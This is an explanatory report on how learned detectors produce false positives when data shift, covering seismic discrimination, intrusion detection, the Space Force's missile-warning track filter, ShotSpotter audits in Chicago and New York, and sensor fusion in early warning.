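Detectors can perform much worse on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), the best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules. It was right 95.08% of the time on one dataset and 99.79% on another when training and test data came from the same source, but its performance dropped sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes a similar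 problem with malware detectors in a study that used six public collections of Windows programs.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, looked for a cause of classifiers' failure on unfamiliar networks. They trained four small classifiers on traffic from one network of industrial devices and tested them on two others. Earlier research had shown that a classifier could score well on a popular dataset by using only the port, a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive a message, because the attacks in that dataset happened to use particular ports.

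To remove the shortcut, Hakim and colleagues replaced the exact port numbers with four broad categories. The two best classifiers then relied overwhelmingly on those categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training network's attacks as in attacks on the first new network, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the second, so the shortcut remained in the coarser feature. A missile-warning developer who replaced exact satellite positions with broad viewing zones could have the same problem.

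This shortcut would tend to cause missed attacks, because the new attacks lack the clue the classifier expects. It would cause false positives only if harmless traffic on the new networks had the clue. The records from the second new network also lacked TCP flags, which mark events such as the opening and closing of a connection, so the researchers entered zeros. The missing measurements may explain part of any loss in performance there.

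Hakim and colleagues found that the mix of traffic could even reverse which new network looked harder. They tested each network once with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events and once with its natural mix, in which attacks made up 10.6% of one and 7.3% of the other. An invented example shows how a reversal can happen:

| Network | Attacks detected | False positive rate | F1 with 50% attacks | F1 with 10% attacks |
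|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| B | 50% | 2% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

When attacks and harmless events are equally common, the classifier seems to do better on network A, where it finds most of the attacks. When harmless events outnumber attacks nine to one, its false positives on that network far outnumber the attacks it labels correctly. F1 combines missed attacks and false positives into one score, so readers interested in false alarms also need the detection and false-positive columns.

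Hakim and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on small labelled samples from one of the new networks. Performance recovered much more for some types of classifier than for others, so a developer cannot assume that a little local data will restore it.

### Separating explosions from earthquakes

States that monitor for secret nuclear tests use seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground. Earthquakes, mine blasts and rockfalls vastly outnumber nuclear tests, so analysts have to tell the tests apart from these other events. They have long used the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength, called the P/S ratio, which tends to be higher for explosions than for earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mainly P waves, which compress the rock as they pass. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which also produces strong S waves that shake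 the rock from side to side.

A neural network can often do better on records from the region it was trained on. Linville, Pankow and Draelos (2019), in *Deep Learning Models Augment Analyst Decisions for Event Discrimination*, trained two types of network on five years of events in Utah, and both agreed with the analysts' labels more than 98% of the time. In 70% of the disagreements, the network was right and the label was wrong. This means about 1% of the labels were wrong even in a well-kept catalogue, so no one could use them to confirm a false positive rate of 0.003% without rechecking them.

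Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and several universities tested what happens in a new region. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, used underground chemical explosions and earthquakes from four parts of the United States:

| Region | Explosions | Earthquakes | Explosion recordings | Earthquake recordings |
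|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada test site | 5 | 110 | 149 | 2,216 |
| Bighorn Mountains, Wyoming | 21 | 19 | 4,394 | 3,297 |
| Mount St. Helens, Washington | 23 | 91 | 1,652 | 26,751 |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 70 | 2,307 | 4,047 |

The official list for the Salton Sea had 76 earthquakes, but six of them were explosions with the wrong label.

Kong and colleagues compared three classifiers: a neural network that used the recorded waveform, one that used only the P/S ratio, and one that combined the two. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen explosion recording scores higher than a randomly chosen earthquake recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

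The waveform network and the combined classifier both reached 0.99 on test recordings from the training regions, while the P/S ratio alone reached 0.872. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of explosions would mislabel about 2% of earthquakes at 0.99 and about 37% at 0.872.

The researchers then trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, repeating this so that each region was tested once. The waveform network and the combined classifier both became significantly worse, while the P/S ratio became only slightly worse. The combined classifier still did best in all four new regions. The ratio had added almost nothing when the training and test records came from the same regions, so a random split would have given the developers no reason to include it.

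If a new region raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, even though false positives could multiply, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The reported losses may therefore understate the increase in false positives that a monitoring agency would face before adjusting its threshold.

There are also far fewer independent tests than recordings. All 8,502 explosion recordings come from 90 explosions, and there were only four moves to a new region. Even if a classifier passed all four, and the regions were a random sample of the world, it could still fail in about half of the remaining regions. This follows from the reasoning behind the rule of three. If *p* is the share of regions where the classifier fails, the upper limit at 95% confidence comes from (1 − *p*)^4 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 0.53. The result is good evidence that classifiers perform worse when moved to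 a new region, but it gives little indication of how well any one of them would do in a fifth.

Using the physical feature alone also produces many errors. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (Kong, Walter and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up using the same regions, found that calling every recording with a P/S ratio above 1 an explosion would mislabel about 10% of earthquake recordings and miss about 35% of explosion recordings. One reason is that the ratio at a single station depends partly on the direction in which the waves left the source. Averaging over several stations reduces this problem.

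The follow-up trained a network with a penalty for answers that broke the P/S rule. Unexpectedly, this network did not consistently beat the ordinary waveform network, and it never beat the combined classifier. The penalty clearly helped in three of the four regions after the researchers removed every recording that contradicted the rule, but a system in service could not filter its recordings this way without already knowing the correct answers. Prior knowledge seems more useful when the classifier receives the physical measurement directly for every new event.

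Wang, Schmandt and colleagues, in *Advancing Local Distance Discrimination of Explosions and Earthquakes*, combined the P/S ratio with the difference between two measures of an event's size. This difference mainly indicates depth, so it helps to separate shallow explosions from deeper earthquakes but is less useful when a harmless event is also shallow.

### Rockfalls and mine blasts

Harmless events other than earthquakes can also resemble an explosion. Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, trained networks to recognise four classes in the Pacific Northwest: earthquakes, explosions, background noise and "surface events" such as rockfalls and avalanches. About 99% of the explosions were probably quarry blasts, so all four classes would count as harmless in nuclear monitoring. The study is still useful if one treats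 the blasts as stand-ins for the threat.

Their two best networks correctly classified 92% and 94% of test recordings from the region. On 10,000 recent events from the region's routine monitoring, the better network detected 93% of explosions with 98% precision, which implies that it misclassified roughly 1% of the earthquakes and surface events as explosions.

The same network did much worse on surface events from a worldwide catalogue. It labelled 420 of the recordings as noise and only 100 as surface events. After the researchers added more noise to the training data, it labelled 270 as noise and 235 as surface events. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the network also often labelled the catalogue's surface events as explosions, which would be false positives for a nuclear monitor.

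The network tended to make the opposite mistake on blasts recorded close to their source, labelling 540 recordings as explosions and 385 as surface events. Adding worldwide surface events and nearby blasts to the training data improved its results on the surface events, but it still did poorly on the blasts. The original version had shown the opposite pattern. The second, smaller network generalised better. The study's abstract reports that it was over 92% accurate outside the region, which is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that performance degraded on outside data. The 92% figure may describe the routine monitoring data, which came from the same region.

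*Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) reports how well its method can work in the new region, a figure that many such studies lack. On events around the Kiruna mine in Sweden, the neural-network method reached at least 90% accuracy and did better than the P/S ratio. A network trained on American explosions and earthquakes scored below 90% on Kiruna's earthquakes and blasts. Since the method could work well at Kiruna, at least some of the lost accuracy came from using a network trained elsewhere.

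It is less clear which difference between the two regions made performance worse. The American explosions were single charges in boreholes near the surface. At Kiruna, miners set off a rapid series of charges 800 to 900 metres underground. Rathnayaka and colleagues leave open whether the rock or the style of blasting mattered more. If it was the blasting, the shift came from people producing a different kind of event, much as the Norwegian scientists did when they launched an unusually large research rocket in 1995.

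Data on nuclear tests are scarce, and many come from a few sites that states used repeatedly. A conference poster, *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination* (2025), therefore kept all recordings from the same location or nuclear test together, in either the training data or the evaluation data. This is a fairer evaluation than scoring the classifier on sites it was trained on. The classifier used physical features such as the dominant frequency and how quickly the vibrations die away.

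Abdel Rehem and Arora, in *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection*, found that neural networks did worse in new regions than a classic method, even at the earlier step of detecting that anything has happened. The classic method compares the average signal over the last few moments with a longer average. A later version of their poster suggests that training on more varied regions helps. In the radar tests, however, training in several scenes did not stop the network from using the background.

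### Which field is closer to missile warning?

Distribution shift has different causes in malware detection and seismology. Malware authors rewrite their programs to escape detection, and ordinary software also changes constantly, so a detector can become outdated even if it stays in the same setting. The physics of earthquakes stays the same, but the rock, local noise and equipment differ between stations. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026), a review, describes a mismatch between training and operating conditions as the norm in seismology and recommends testing classifiers on whole regions absent from their training data.

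For false positives, explosion monitoring is the closer comparison. Its sensors, like a warning satellite's, record a physical process against a natural background, and most of the harmless events they detect are not deliberate imitations of a threat. Both fields must also rely on substitutes for the threat, such as chemical explosions for nuclear ones and test launches for missile attacks. A missile's flame provides physical clues comparable to the P/S ratio, such as its spectrum and acceleration, and Kong and colleagues' results support giving a classifier those measurements directly. The measurements may seem redundant on familiar data and help only when the classifier is applied to data from a new satellite.

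Computer security is a better guide to deliberate deception. An opponent could change a missile's flight path or jam a sensor, as an intruder changes a program to avoid detection. These tactics would often cause the system to miss attacks, but decoys, which are harmless objects that imitate warheads, are designed to cause false positives. Security data also show what happens when the mix of events changes quickly, as it would in a crisis.

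Neither field uses quite the same instruments as early warning. Seismic stations stay in one place, and analysts can often compare readings from many of them before reaching a conclusion. A warning satellite can view several regions with the same detector, so the region can change without the instrument changing. But a new generation of satellites changes the instrument for every region at once.

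The United States probably has the records to test that change directly. Its older Defense Support Program satellites and newer SBIRS satellites were in orbit together for years and must have observed many of the same launches and fires. Engineers could train a classifier on the older satellites' recordings and test it on the newer ones' recordings of the same events. Any increase in false positives would come from the instrument or the viewing angle, because the events would be identical.

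## Records of learned detectors in service

The best-documented learned classifier for missile warning is the US Space Force's False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, a filter meant to reduce the roughly 1,200 false tracks for every real event, but its public documentation is little more than press releases, a supplier's web page and a few news stories. Civilian systems that detect gunfire from audio or guns in video have a much fuller record, because the public can find out what happened when the police arrived.

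### The Space Force's filter

The filter began as an entry in a 2022 staff competition at Space Systems Command, where it won $3 million of its $5.4 million budget. According to Sodders, it analyses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and sorts real events from false ones as the data arrive. Its developers planned to add it to the existing system without disturbing the software that creates the tracks.

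The training data come from operational logs. *Ground Systems*, a web page from the supplier, Northrop Grumman, describes them as historical SBIRS records of real and false tracks. Training on real recordings is a big advantage. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research system with a similar filter for infrared satellite data, but its developers trained it on synthetic data. They evaluated it with six Space Force operators, which can reasonably show whether operators like the tool but not how the filter would handle real sensor data.

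Crews see 6,500 candidate events a month, or about nine an hour. Removing 80% of the false ones, as in the proof-of-concept study, would leave about two an hour. On its page, Northrop Grumman promises a 70% reduction, which would leave 360 false tracks for each real event, compared with 240 at 80%.

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the filter classifies as false. Sodders writes that the filter will reduce the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that the software would mark a track as probably not a missile but still present it to the operator, who would decide. Hiding tracks could mean that nobody looks at a real launch if the filter makes a mistake, while labelling them lets an operator correct the mistake but leaves just as many tracks to look at as before. The finished software may hide the obvious cases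 and label the doubtful ones.

### Testing the claim of no lost missiles

The filter discarded no real tracks in that study, but the 100,000 included perhaps only 83 real ones, so its miss rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a filter would have discarded about seven of the nearly 200 Iranian missiles that a SBIRS crew helped to track in October 2024 (Ayre 2026, *Seconds Matter*).

Three years of launches at the 2020 rate would supply about 3,000 real tracks. If a detector missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall to 0.1%.

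How the engineers chose the threshold also matters. If they scored every track in the study and then set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring real one, the filter would discard no real tracks in the study, however poor the classifier was. A poor classifier would only remove fewer false tracks. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but the absence of misses would then not count as a test result.

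The next missile could score lower than all the earlier ones. If it comes from the same distribution as the 83 real tracks, it is equally likely to take any of the 84 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 84 chance (1.2%) of ranking last and falling below the threshold. In an attack with 200 missiles, the filter would reject about 2.4 of them on average. The Space Force has not described how it set the threshold or whether it tested the filter on separate tracks, so this calculation may not apply.

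### Why fewer false tracks may not mean fewer false alarms

Crews already dismiss nearly all false tracks before sending a warning, and the ones that could fool a crew are probably those that look most like missiles. A filter that scores tracks by speed, altitude and motion will tend to rate these highest and let them through.

Suppose 2 of every 1,200 false tracks are convincing enough to fool an operator. If a filter removes 960 easy cases and leaves 240 tracks, including both convincing ones, the number of false tracks falls by 80% but the number of possible false alarms stays the same.

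The filter could still help indirectly, because a crew that sees two tracks an hour instead of nine has more time to examine each one. It might also do harm if operators assume that any track it lets through is probably real. The published figures count tracks rather than warnings, so they cannot show whether the filter helps or harms.

### From planned acceptance to FORGE

In November 2023, the Space Force expected to accept the filter for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the start of operational use in the ground stations for the geosynchronous SBIRS satellites. It is unclear whether the filter entered use that year.

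The Space Force's 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted other new warning software on 23 September 2025. It was the second delivery of FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), a ground system that processes data from missile-warning satellites. Neither Space Operations Command, which the squadron belongs to, nor Space Systems Command, which bought the software, mentioned the false-track filter in their announcements.

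FORGE's processing software comes from a different company, SciTec, so the filter may have gone into the older SBIRS ground system instead. The Space Force may also have delayed the filter, dropped it or put it into service without announcing it.

FORGE has learned components of its own. In a press release, SciTec (2025) claims "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the software makes the system much more sensitive, so it can detect more and stealthier threats sooner. The company gives no figures for false tracks, a serious omission because greater sensitivity usually produces more of them. Stengel, whose company supplies the filter, told C4ISRNET that "as sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get."

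### What would change the filter's data

A more sensitive sensor picks up faint events that the old one missed, so the archive contains few examples of them. This is covariate shift, and new software can cause it even when the satellites stay the same. The filter learned from tracks that the SBIRS software created. If FORGE picks out fainter signals or estimates altitude differently, the same forest fire could produce a track with different features.

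FORGE will also serve new types of satellite in geosynchronous, polar, medium and low orbits, while Reim describes a filter for geosynchronous satellites only. A low-orbit satellite moves quickly over the ground and sees an event from a constantly changing angle, so its tracks could contain different errors from a geosynchronous satellite's. According to GAO, the planned low-orbit tracking satellites will each need replacing about every five years. Engineers would therefore need to check the filter against new hardware regularly.

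Stengel said that his company has to add weapons to the training scenarios when countries develop or modify them. Someone first has to record the new missile in flight or guess its behaviour well enough to simulate it. Until then, the filter could discard a real missile because it flies in an unfamiliar way. The engineers could lower the threshold as a precaution, but that would let more false tracks through. In a September 2026 request for new software, which Peck quotes, the Pentagon complained that it is hard to "keep threat models current" with existing tools.

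War also changes the mix of real and false tracks. Ayre reports that Iran launched more than 150 missiles towards Israel within hours in April 2024. Crews would ordinarily have seen about 45 candidate events, nearly all harmless, in five hours, the assumed length of the attack. With 150 missiles added, more than three-quarters of the tracks would have been real.

A filter set to the peacetime ratio of missiles to harmless events could discard real missiles in such an attack. If a track's features are 100 times as common among missiles as among harmless events, then by Bayes' rule the odds that it is real are 100 × (1/1,200), or 1 to 12, in peacetime. During the attack they are 100 × (150/45), or about 333 to 1. A filter that discards every track with less than a 10% chance of being real would discard this one in peacetime, and would also discard it during the attack unless someone updated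 the ratio.

### Gunshot detection in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, listens for gunfire through microphones placed around a city. An algorithm flags sounds that resemble gunshots and works out their location from the times and angles at which they reached several sensors. An employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. As in missile warning, software flags a possible threat, a person checks it and an armed force responds. Each alert therefore depends on both the algorithm and the reviewer. Neither of the audits below explains how SoundThinking developed the algorithm.

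The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 17 months of alerts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* examines eight months in 2022 and 2023, including a detailed study of June 2023:

| | Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | New York, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that police responded to | 50,176 | 940 |
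| Alerts with supporting evidence | 4,556 (9.1%) | 122 (13%) |
| Alerts that police judged unfounded | No separate figure | 47 (5%) |
| Alerts that police could not confirm | No separate figure | 771 (82%) |

Chicago and New York accepted different evidence. In Chicago, supporting evidence meant a police report of a crime that probably involved a gun. In New York, a victim, a witness, a bullet casing, a video or a 911 call reporting a shooting could confirm an alert. Across the eight months in New York, the share of alerts confirmed ranged from 8% to 20%.

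Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises Chicago's figure from 9.1% to 10.9%. The Inspector General's office also kept duplicate records in its count, and the data contained 8,379 events tagged as duplicates. That number is so close to 8,346 that the duplicates may be mostly the alerts without an outcome, in which case 10.9% is the better figure.

In New York, officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on ShotSpotter alerts that they could not confirm or judged unfounded. But they reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds faster on average than they reached outdoor shootings reported by 911 calls, and nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings.

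False positives can also affect how officers treat people later. In some Chicago investigatory stop reports, officers cited the overall number of alerts in an area instead of a particular alert. If many of those alerts were false, their number made the area look more dangerous than it was. A warning crew could make a similar mistake if a run of false tracks from one country made the next track seem more believable.

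### A contract that rewards extra alerts

New York's contract set ShotSpotter a target of 90% on this score:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts false alerts as well as correct ones, so it does not measure the detection rate. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, failed to detect 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5. Its score was 105/(105 + 25 + 5), or 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts, all of them false, its score would have risen to 270/300, or 90%.

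A real detection rate would count only real shootings in the numerator. If a fifth of those 105 alerts were confirmed shootings, as in the best month the auditors sampled citywide, ShotSpotter detected 21 of 51 shootings, or 41%. This estimate is pessimistic because some unconfirmed alerts were probably real shootings too.

The company lost two weeks of fees for the borough if it missed the target often enough, but faced no financial penalty for false alerts, so it had a strong incentive to keep the threshold low. The auditors did not accuse the company of sending doubtful alerts on purpose, though the comptroller later refused to register the contract's renewal. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* lists the incentive to over-report among the audit's findings.

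### When an unconfirmed alert is real

Someone can fire a gun into the air and leave before the police arrive. A revolver leaves no casings on the ground, and officers may overlook casings in the dark. An alert for which police found no evidence could therefore be a real gunshot, so the audits do not give ShotSpotter's precision.

They do put limits on it. In New York in June 2023, at least 13% of the alerts were real, because police confirmed them, and at most 95%, because police judged the other 5% unfounded (assuming that both judgements were right). Where the true figure lies depends on *q*, the share of real shootings that officers are able to confirm. If officers never confirm a false alert, the confirmed share equals precision multiplied by *q*, so precision is 13% divided by *q*:

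| Share of real shootings that officers can confirm (*q*) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 13.7% | 95% |

Nearly all the alerts could be real only if officers failed to confirm about six of every seven shootings. That rate seems high, given that officers arrived within four minutes on average and a 911 call counted as confirmation. It is still possible, and neither audit measured *q*.

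The Chicago report cites a 2016 study by Carr and Doleac, which found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington led to a 911 call reporting gunfire. This appears to support a low *q*, but the study counted incidents using ShotSpotter data. If many of those incidents were fireworks, few people would have reported gunfire, and the percentage would be similarly low.

SoundThinking denies that its alerts are often false. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, the company argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. This is circular as a defense of accuracy, because it treats every alert as proof that the alert was correct. The recordings would be useful evidence if independent listeners classified them without knowing the company's decision. The company also told Smart Cities Dive that the New York audit focused on the wrong metrics. In *SoundThinking Dispatches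 NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) wrote that the audit mystified them.

New York's police made a better objection, which was that the audit used only what officers found at the scene and so missed any evidence that turned up later. But the police do not record whether later evidence confirms an alert, so the size of this effect is unknown. Chicago's Inspector General's office found a similar problem there. It concluded that if the police had better evidence of ShotSpotter's value, their record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis", as PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports. Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general responsible for the report, said that the report was "not about technological accuracy", according to EFF (2021).

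The Space Force's archive of false tracks could have the same weakness. If a crew once dismissed a real launch as a false track, the archive may still label it false, and the filter would get credit for discarding it. If just one in 2,000 of the 100,000 tracks were mislabelled this way, the archive would contain 50 real launches labelled as false, compared with about 83 labelled as real. Analysts can correct some labels with radar or intelligence reports, but "no real events discarded" can only mean that the filter discarded no events that somebody had recognised as real.

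### Cameras that took harmless objects for guns

On 20 October 2025, software connected to the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student as possibly carrying a gun. He had been holding an empty Doritos packet. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

The software came from a company called Omnilert, and people are supposed to check its alerts before anyone acts on them. In this case, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, according to a letter the principal sent to families. The principal had not realised that it had been cancelled and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, because it had quickly put a possible threat in front of people for verification.

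In December 2025, a middle school in Florida went into lockdown after software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet. The company's own reviewers had passed the alert on. ZeroEyes defended the decision, saying the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle.

These are individual cases that reached the news, so they are weak evidence of how often such systems are wrong. The number of images makes some false positives almost inevitable. Suppose a school district has 1,000 cameras and its software checks one image a second from each for ten hours a day. That is 36 million images a day. Even if the software misclassified only one harmless image in 100 million as showing a gun, it would produce a false positive about every three days.

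### How much of this is distribution shift?

None of the false positives in these records can be confidently attributed to distribution shift. That would require knowing both that the data changed and that the detector did better before the change.

The false alarm over the Doritos packet could be a case of distribution shift, if the training images included few crumpled packets in people's hands. It could also be an ordinary mistake, since some packets look like guns on a poor camera and any threshold allows some errors. Omnilert could find out by testing the software on new images of people holding packets and comparing the false positive rate with its original test results. The police search also happened because the principal did not learn of the alert's cancellation in time, a problem that more training data would not have fixed.

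Fireworks are a known source of false positives for ShotSpotter, and the company discussed them in a 2014 technical paper. Because the designers knew about them, fireworks are unlikely to be a case of distribution shift unless they suddenly became much more common. The monthly figures in the Chicago report allow a rough check. Alerts rose from 1,270 in February 2020 to 4,000 in May 2021, but the share with evidence of a gun crime stayed between 7% and 11% every month. In July 2020, when fireworks should have caused the most false positives, the share was 10.5%, slightly above average. These figures show no sudden failure, although the human reviewers could have hidden one by rejecting more of the algorithm's detections.

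In New York, the confirmed share fell from 20% in July 2022 to between 8% and 13% in the first half of 2023. Less gunfire in winter, with the same amount of other noise, would be a prior shift and could lower the share. But the share was still only 13% in June 2023, so the season does not explain the whole difference. Changes in police work or reviewers' decisions could also be responsible.

Manhattan is the strongest candidate for distribution shift, but the errors there were missed shootings. ShotSpotter fell short of its 90% target in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022, while in 2022 it met the target in the other boroughs. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem. Those conditions could make gunshots sound unlike the examples used to develop the algorithm, or stop the sound from reaching enough sensors. The company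 moved and replaced sensors, and the score rose above 90% in the first half of 2023, which suggests that the sensors' positions were at least part of the problem. However, the score also rises with every false alert, so a higher score does not establish that detection improved.

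## Whether a second sensor or a human operator catches the error

A classifier's false positive becomes a false alarm only if it gets past every later check. The US warning chain relies mainly on two checks. A second type of sensor has to confirm the attack, and people have to accept the evidence. Both helped in June 1980, when NORAD's officers doubted the missile counts on other command posts' screens because no radar or satellite had detected a launch. Learned classifiers could weaken these checks if they introduce the same source of error into both sensors, or if a crew accepts a high-confidence score without questioning it.

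### Heat and radar echoes

Dual phenomenology works because few harmless things resemble a missile in two physically different ways. A satellite detects the heat of the engine, while a radar detects radio waves reflected from the missile's body. Sunlit cloud can look like an engine flare to a satellite, but it doesn't return a missile's radar echo. In 1960 the radars at Thule picked up echoes from the moon, which doesn't produce an engine flare.

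To measure how much of this double protection is available, the US instruction SI 534-16 rates the infrared and radar systems by the share of a threat area that each can cover, as Hayes explains. Coverage of at least 75% is rated green, 25% to 74.9% is yellow, and anything less is red. Two green ratings guarantee only that both systems cover at least half of the area, because each could miss a different quarter of it. The real overlap is probably larger.

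For theatre warning, the instruction also describes "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites view the same area from different angles. This helps locate a missile in three dimensions. It could also expose a reflection like the one in 1983, which depended on the viewing angle. But both satellites measure heat, so the same fire may look like a launch to both.

Sensor sites also send the same data over several communication paths in case one fails, so a second message may not be a second confirmation. A computer at the receiving end deletes the duplicates. The instruction treats a "double release", one missile reported under two track numbers, as an error. Anyone applying dual phenomenology has to know which sensor each report came from.

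If each sensor type detects 99% of real attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect the same attack only about 98% of the time, so a rule that requires both roughly doubles the number of missed attacks. The rule also means waiting for the missile to climb into a radar's view.

### How a shared cause defeats the rule

Suppose each of two sensor types wrongly indicates an attack in one out of every 1,000 fixed-length periods. If the errors are independent, the chance that both occur in the same period is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

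Now suppose that some condition misleads both sensor types at once, with probability *c* in any period. Let *p* be the chance that one type errs for reasons of its own. Then:

chance of a joint error = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*²

The first term covers the periods in which the shared condition occurs. The second covers the remaining periods, in which both types would have to err by coincidence. With *p* at 1/1,000, the results are:

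| How often the shared condition occurs | Joint errors per million periods |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| Once in 1,000,000 periods | 2 |
| Once in 100,000 periods | 11 |
| Once in 10,000 periods | 101 |

A condition that occurs once in 10,000 periods therefore makes joint errors about 100 times more frequent. If a period is an hour, the average time between joint errors falls from 114 years to about 14 months.

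Testing each sensor type separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the shared condition raises each type's error rate only from 10 to 11 in 10,000 periods. But when one type has erred, the chance that the other has erred too is about 9% with the shared condition, compared with 0.1% if their errors are independent.

If engineers cut each sensor type's own errors to a tenth, joint errors would fall only from 101 per million periods to 100. Finding and removing the shared condition would reduce them far more.

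### Where a shared cause could come from

The simplest cause of a false alarm shared by two sensors is a real rocket that isn't an attack. The research rocket that Norway launched in 1995 had a hot engine and a solid body, so an infrared satellite could have confirmed the Russian radar detection without showing the rocket's purpose.

Learned classifiers add further ways for two sensors to make the same error, although no public evidence shows that any of these has occurred in a warning system. Developers might train an infrared classifier and a radar classifier on the same simulated attacks. If the simulated missiles all follow one flight path, both classifiers could learn to treat that path as a sign of attack. Both would then mistake a harmless rocket on that path for an attack. The same analysts might also label both sets of training data and make the same mistakes in each.

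An enemy could deliberately create a shared cause of error. Horowitz and colleagues warn of data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data so that a model learns the wrong thing. Poisoning a common archive could affect every classifier trained on it.

The sensors can also influence each other. Radar operators use a satellite's report to decide where to look. If the radar software also lowers its detection threshold in that part of the sky, a false satellite report makes a false radar confirmation more likely.

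The second sensor is least independent of the first when a single model processes the data from both. The satellite and the radar measure different physical effects, but one error in the model can undo the benefit of having both. The 1979 exercise data at NORAD bypassed the sensors in a similar way, because the simulated attack entered the system after the point where a real radar or satellite could contradict it.

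### The debate over fused verdicts in China

Richter and Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026, argue that China's research on combining sensors undermines dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent types of sensor must confirm an attack. China has the equipment to apply the rule, since it has both infrared satellites and large radars. But an operator must also be able to trace each confirmation to its sensor, and combining data from several sensors into a single assessment can make this harder.

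Richter and Tom cite several Chinese papers. In one, people associated with the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang sought to make ballistic missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing sensor data. Two others, from 2017 and 2018, used AI-assisted models to combine a missile's characteristics, as measured by several sensors, into one output. Richter and Tom fear that operators with only minutes to decide would rely on a combined output reported with high confidence instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

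There is a serious case that sensor fusion guards against false alarms. Combining sensors reduces the effect of noise or a fault in any one of them, keeps the system working if one fails, and speeds up detection. Several Chinese analysts also believe that AI can improve the quality of warning data, help tell real alarms from false ones, and give leaders more time.

Whether it is depends on the rule for combining the evidence. A common method gives each reading a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if there is an attack than if there isn't. If the readings are independent, the method multiplies the ratios. Suppose a fused system reports an attack when the product exceeds 1,000, while a dual rule requires each sensor's ratio to exceed 100 (the numbers are invented):

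| Event | Infrared ratio | Radar ratio | Product | Fused verdict | Dual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear attack | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | Attack | Attack |
| Faint attack | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | Attack | No attack |
| Sunlit cloud | 100,000 | 1/20 | 5,000 | Attack | No attack |

Fusion detects the faint attack, which the dual rule misses because neither sensor's confidence score is high enough alone. With the sunlit cloud, the radar reading is evidence against an attack, but the infrared classifier's overconfident score outweighs it. An operator who saw only the product could not tell these two events apart.

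Multiplying the ratios is also wrong when the readings have a shared cause. In the extreme case, the second ratio of 60 adds no information, and the correct combined ratio is 60 instead of 3,600.

A single number can hide disagreement among people as well. An opinion article summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* notes that President Obama's advisers disagreed in 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. The article describes a hypothetical AI system that reduces their views to a probability of 63.7%. It also predicts that US intelligence agencies will rely on the same models. If they do, one model's mistake could lead several agencies to the same wrong conclusion.

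Richter and Tom are careful about how much they know. They write that fusion does not necessarily mean China lacks a dual phenomenology requirement, and that secrecy makes a confident assessment difficult. Three things would make them think such a requirement more likely:

- Fused results play only an advisory role in decisions about nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
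- Chinese leaders discuss the risk of false alarms more often.

They find little sign of these in Chinese journals, but they do find some awareness of the danger. In 2021, a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

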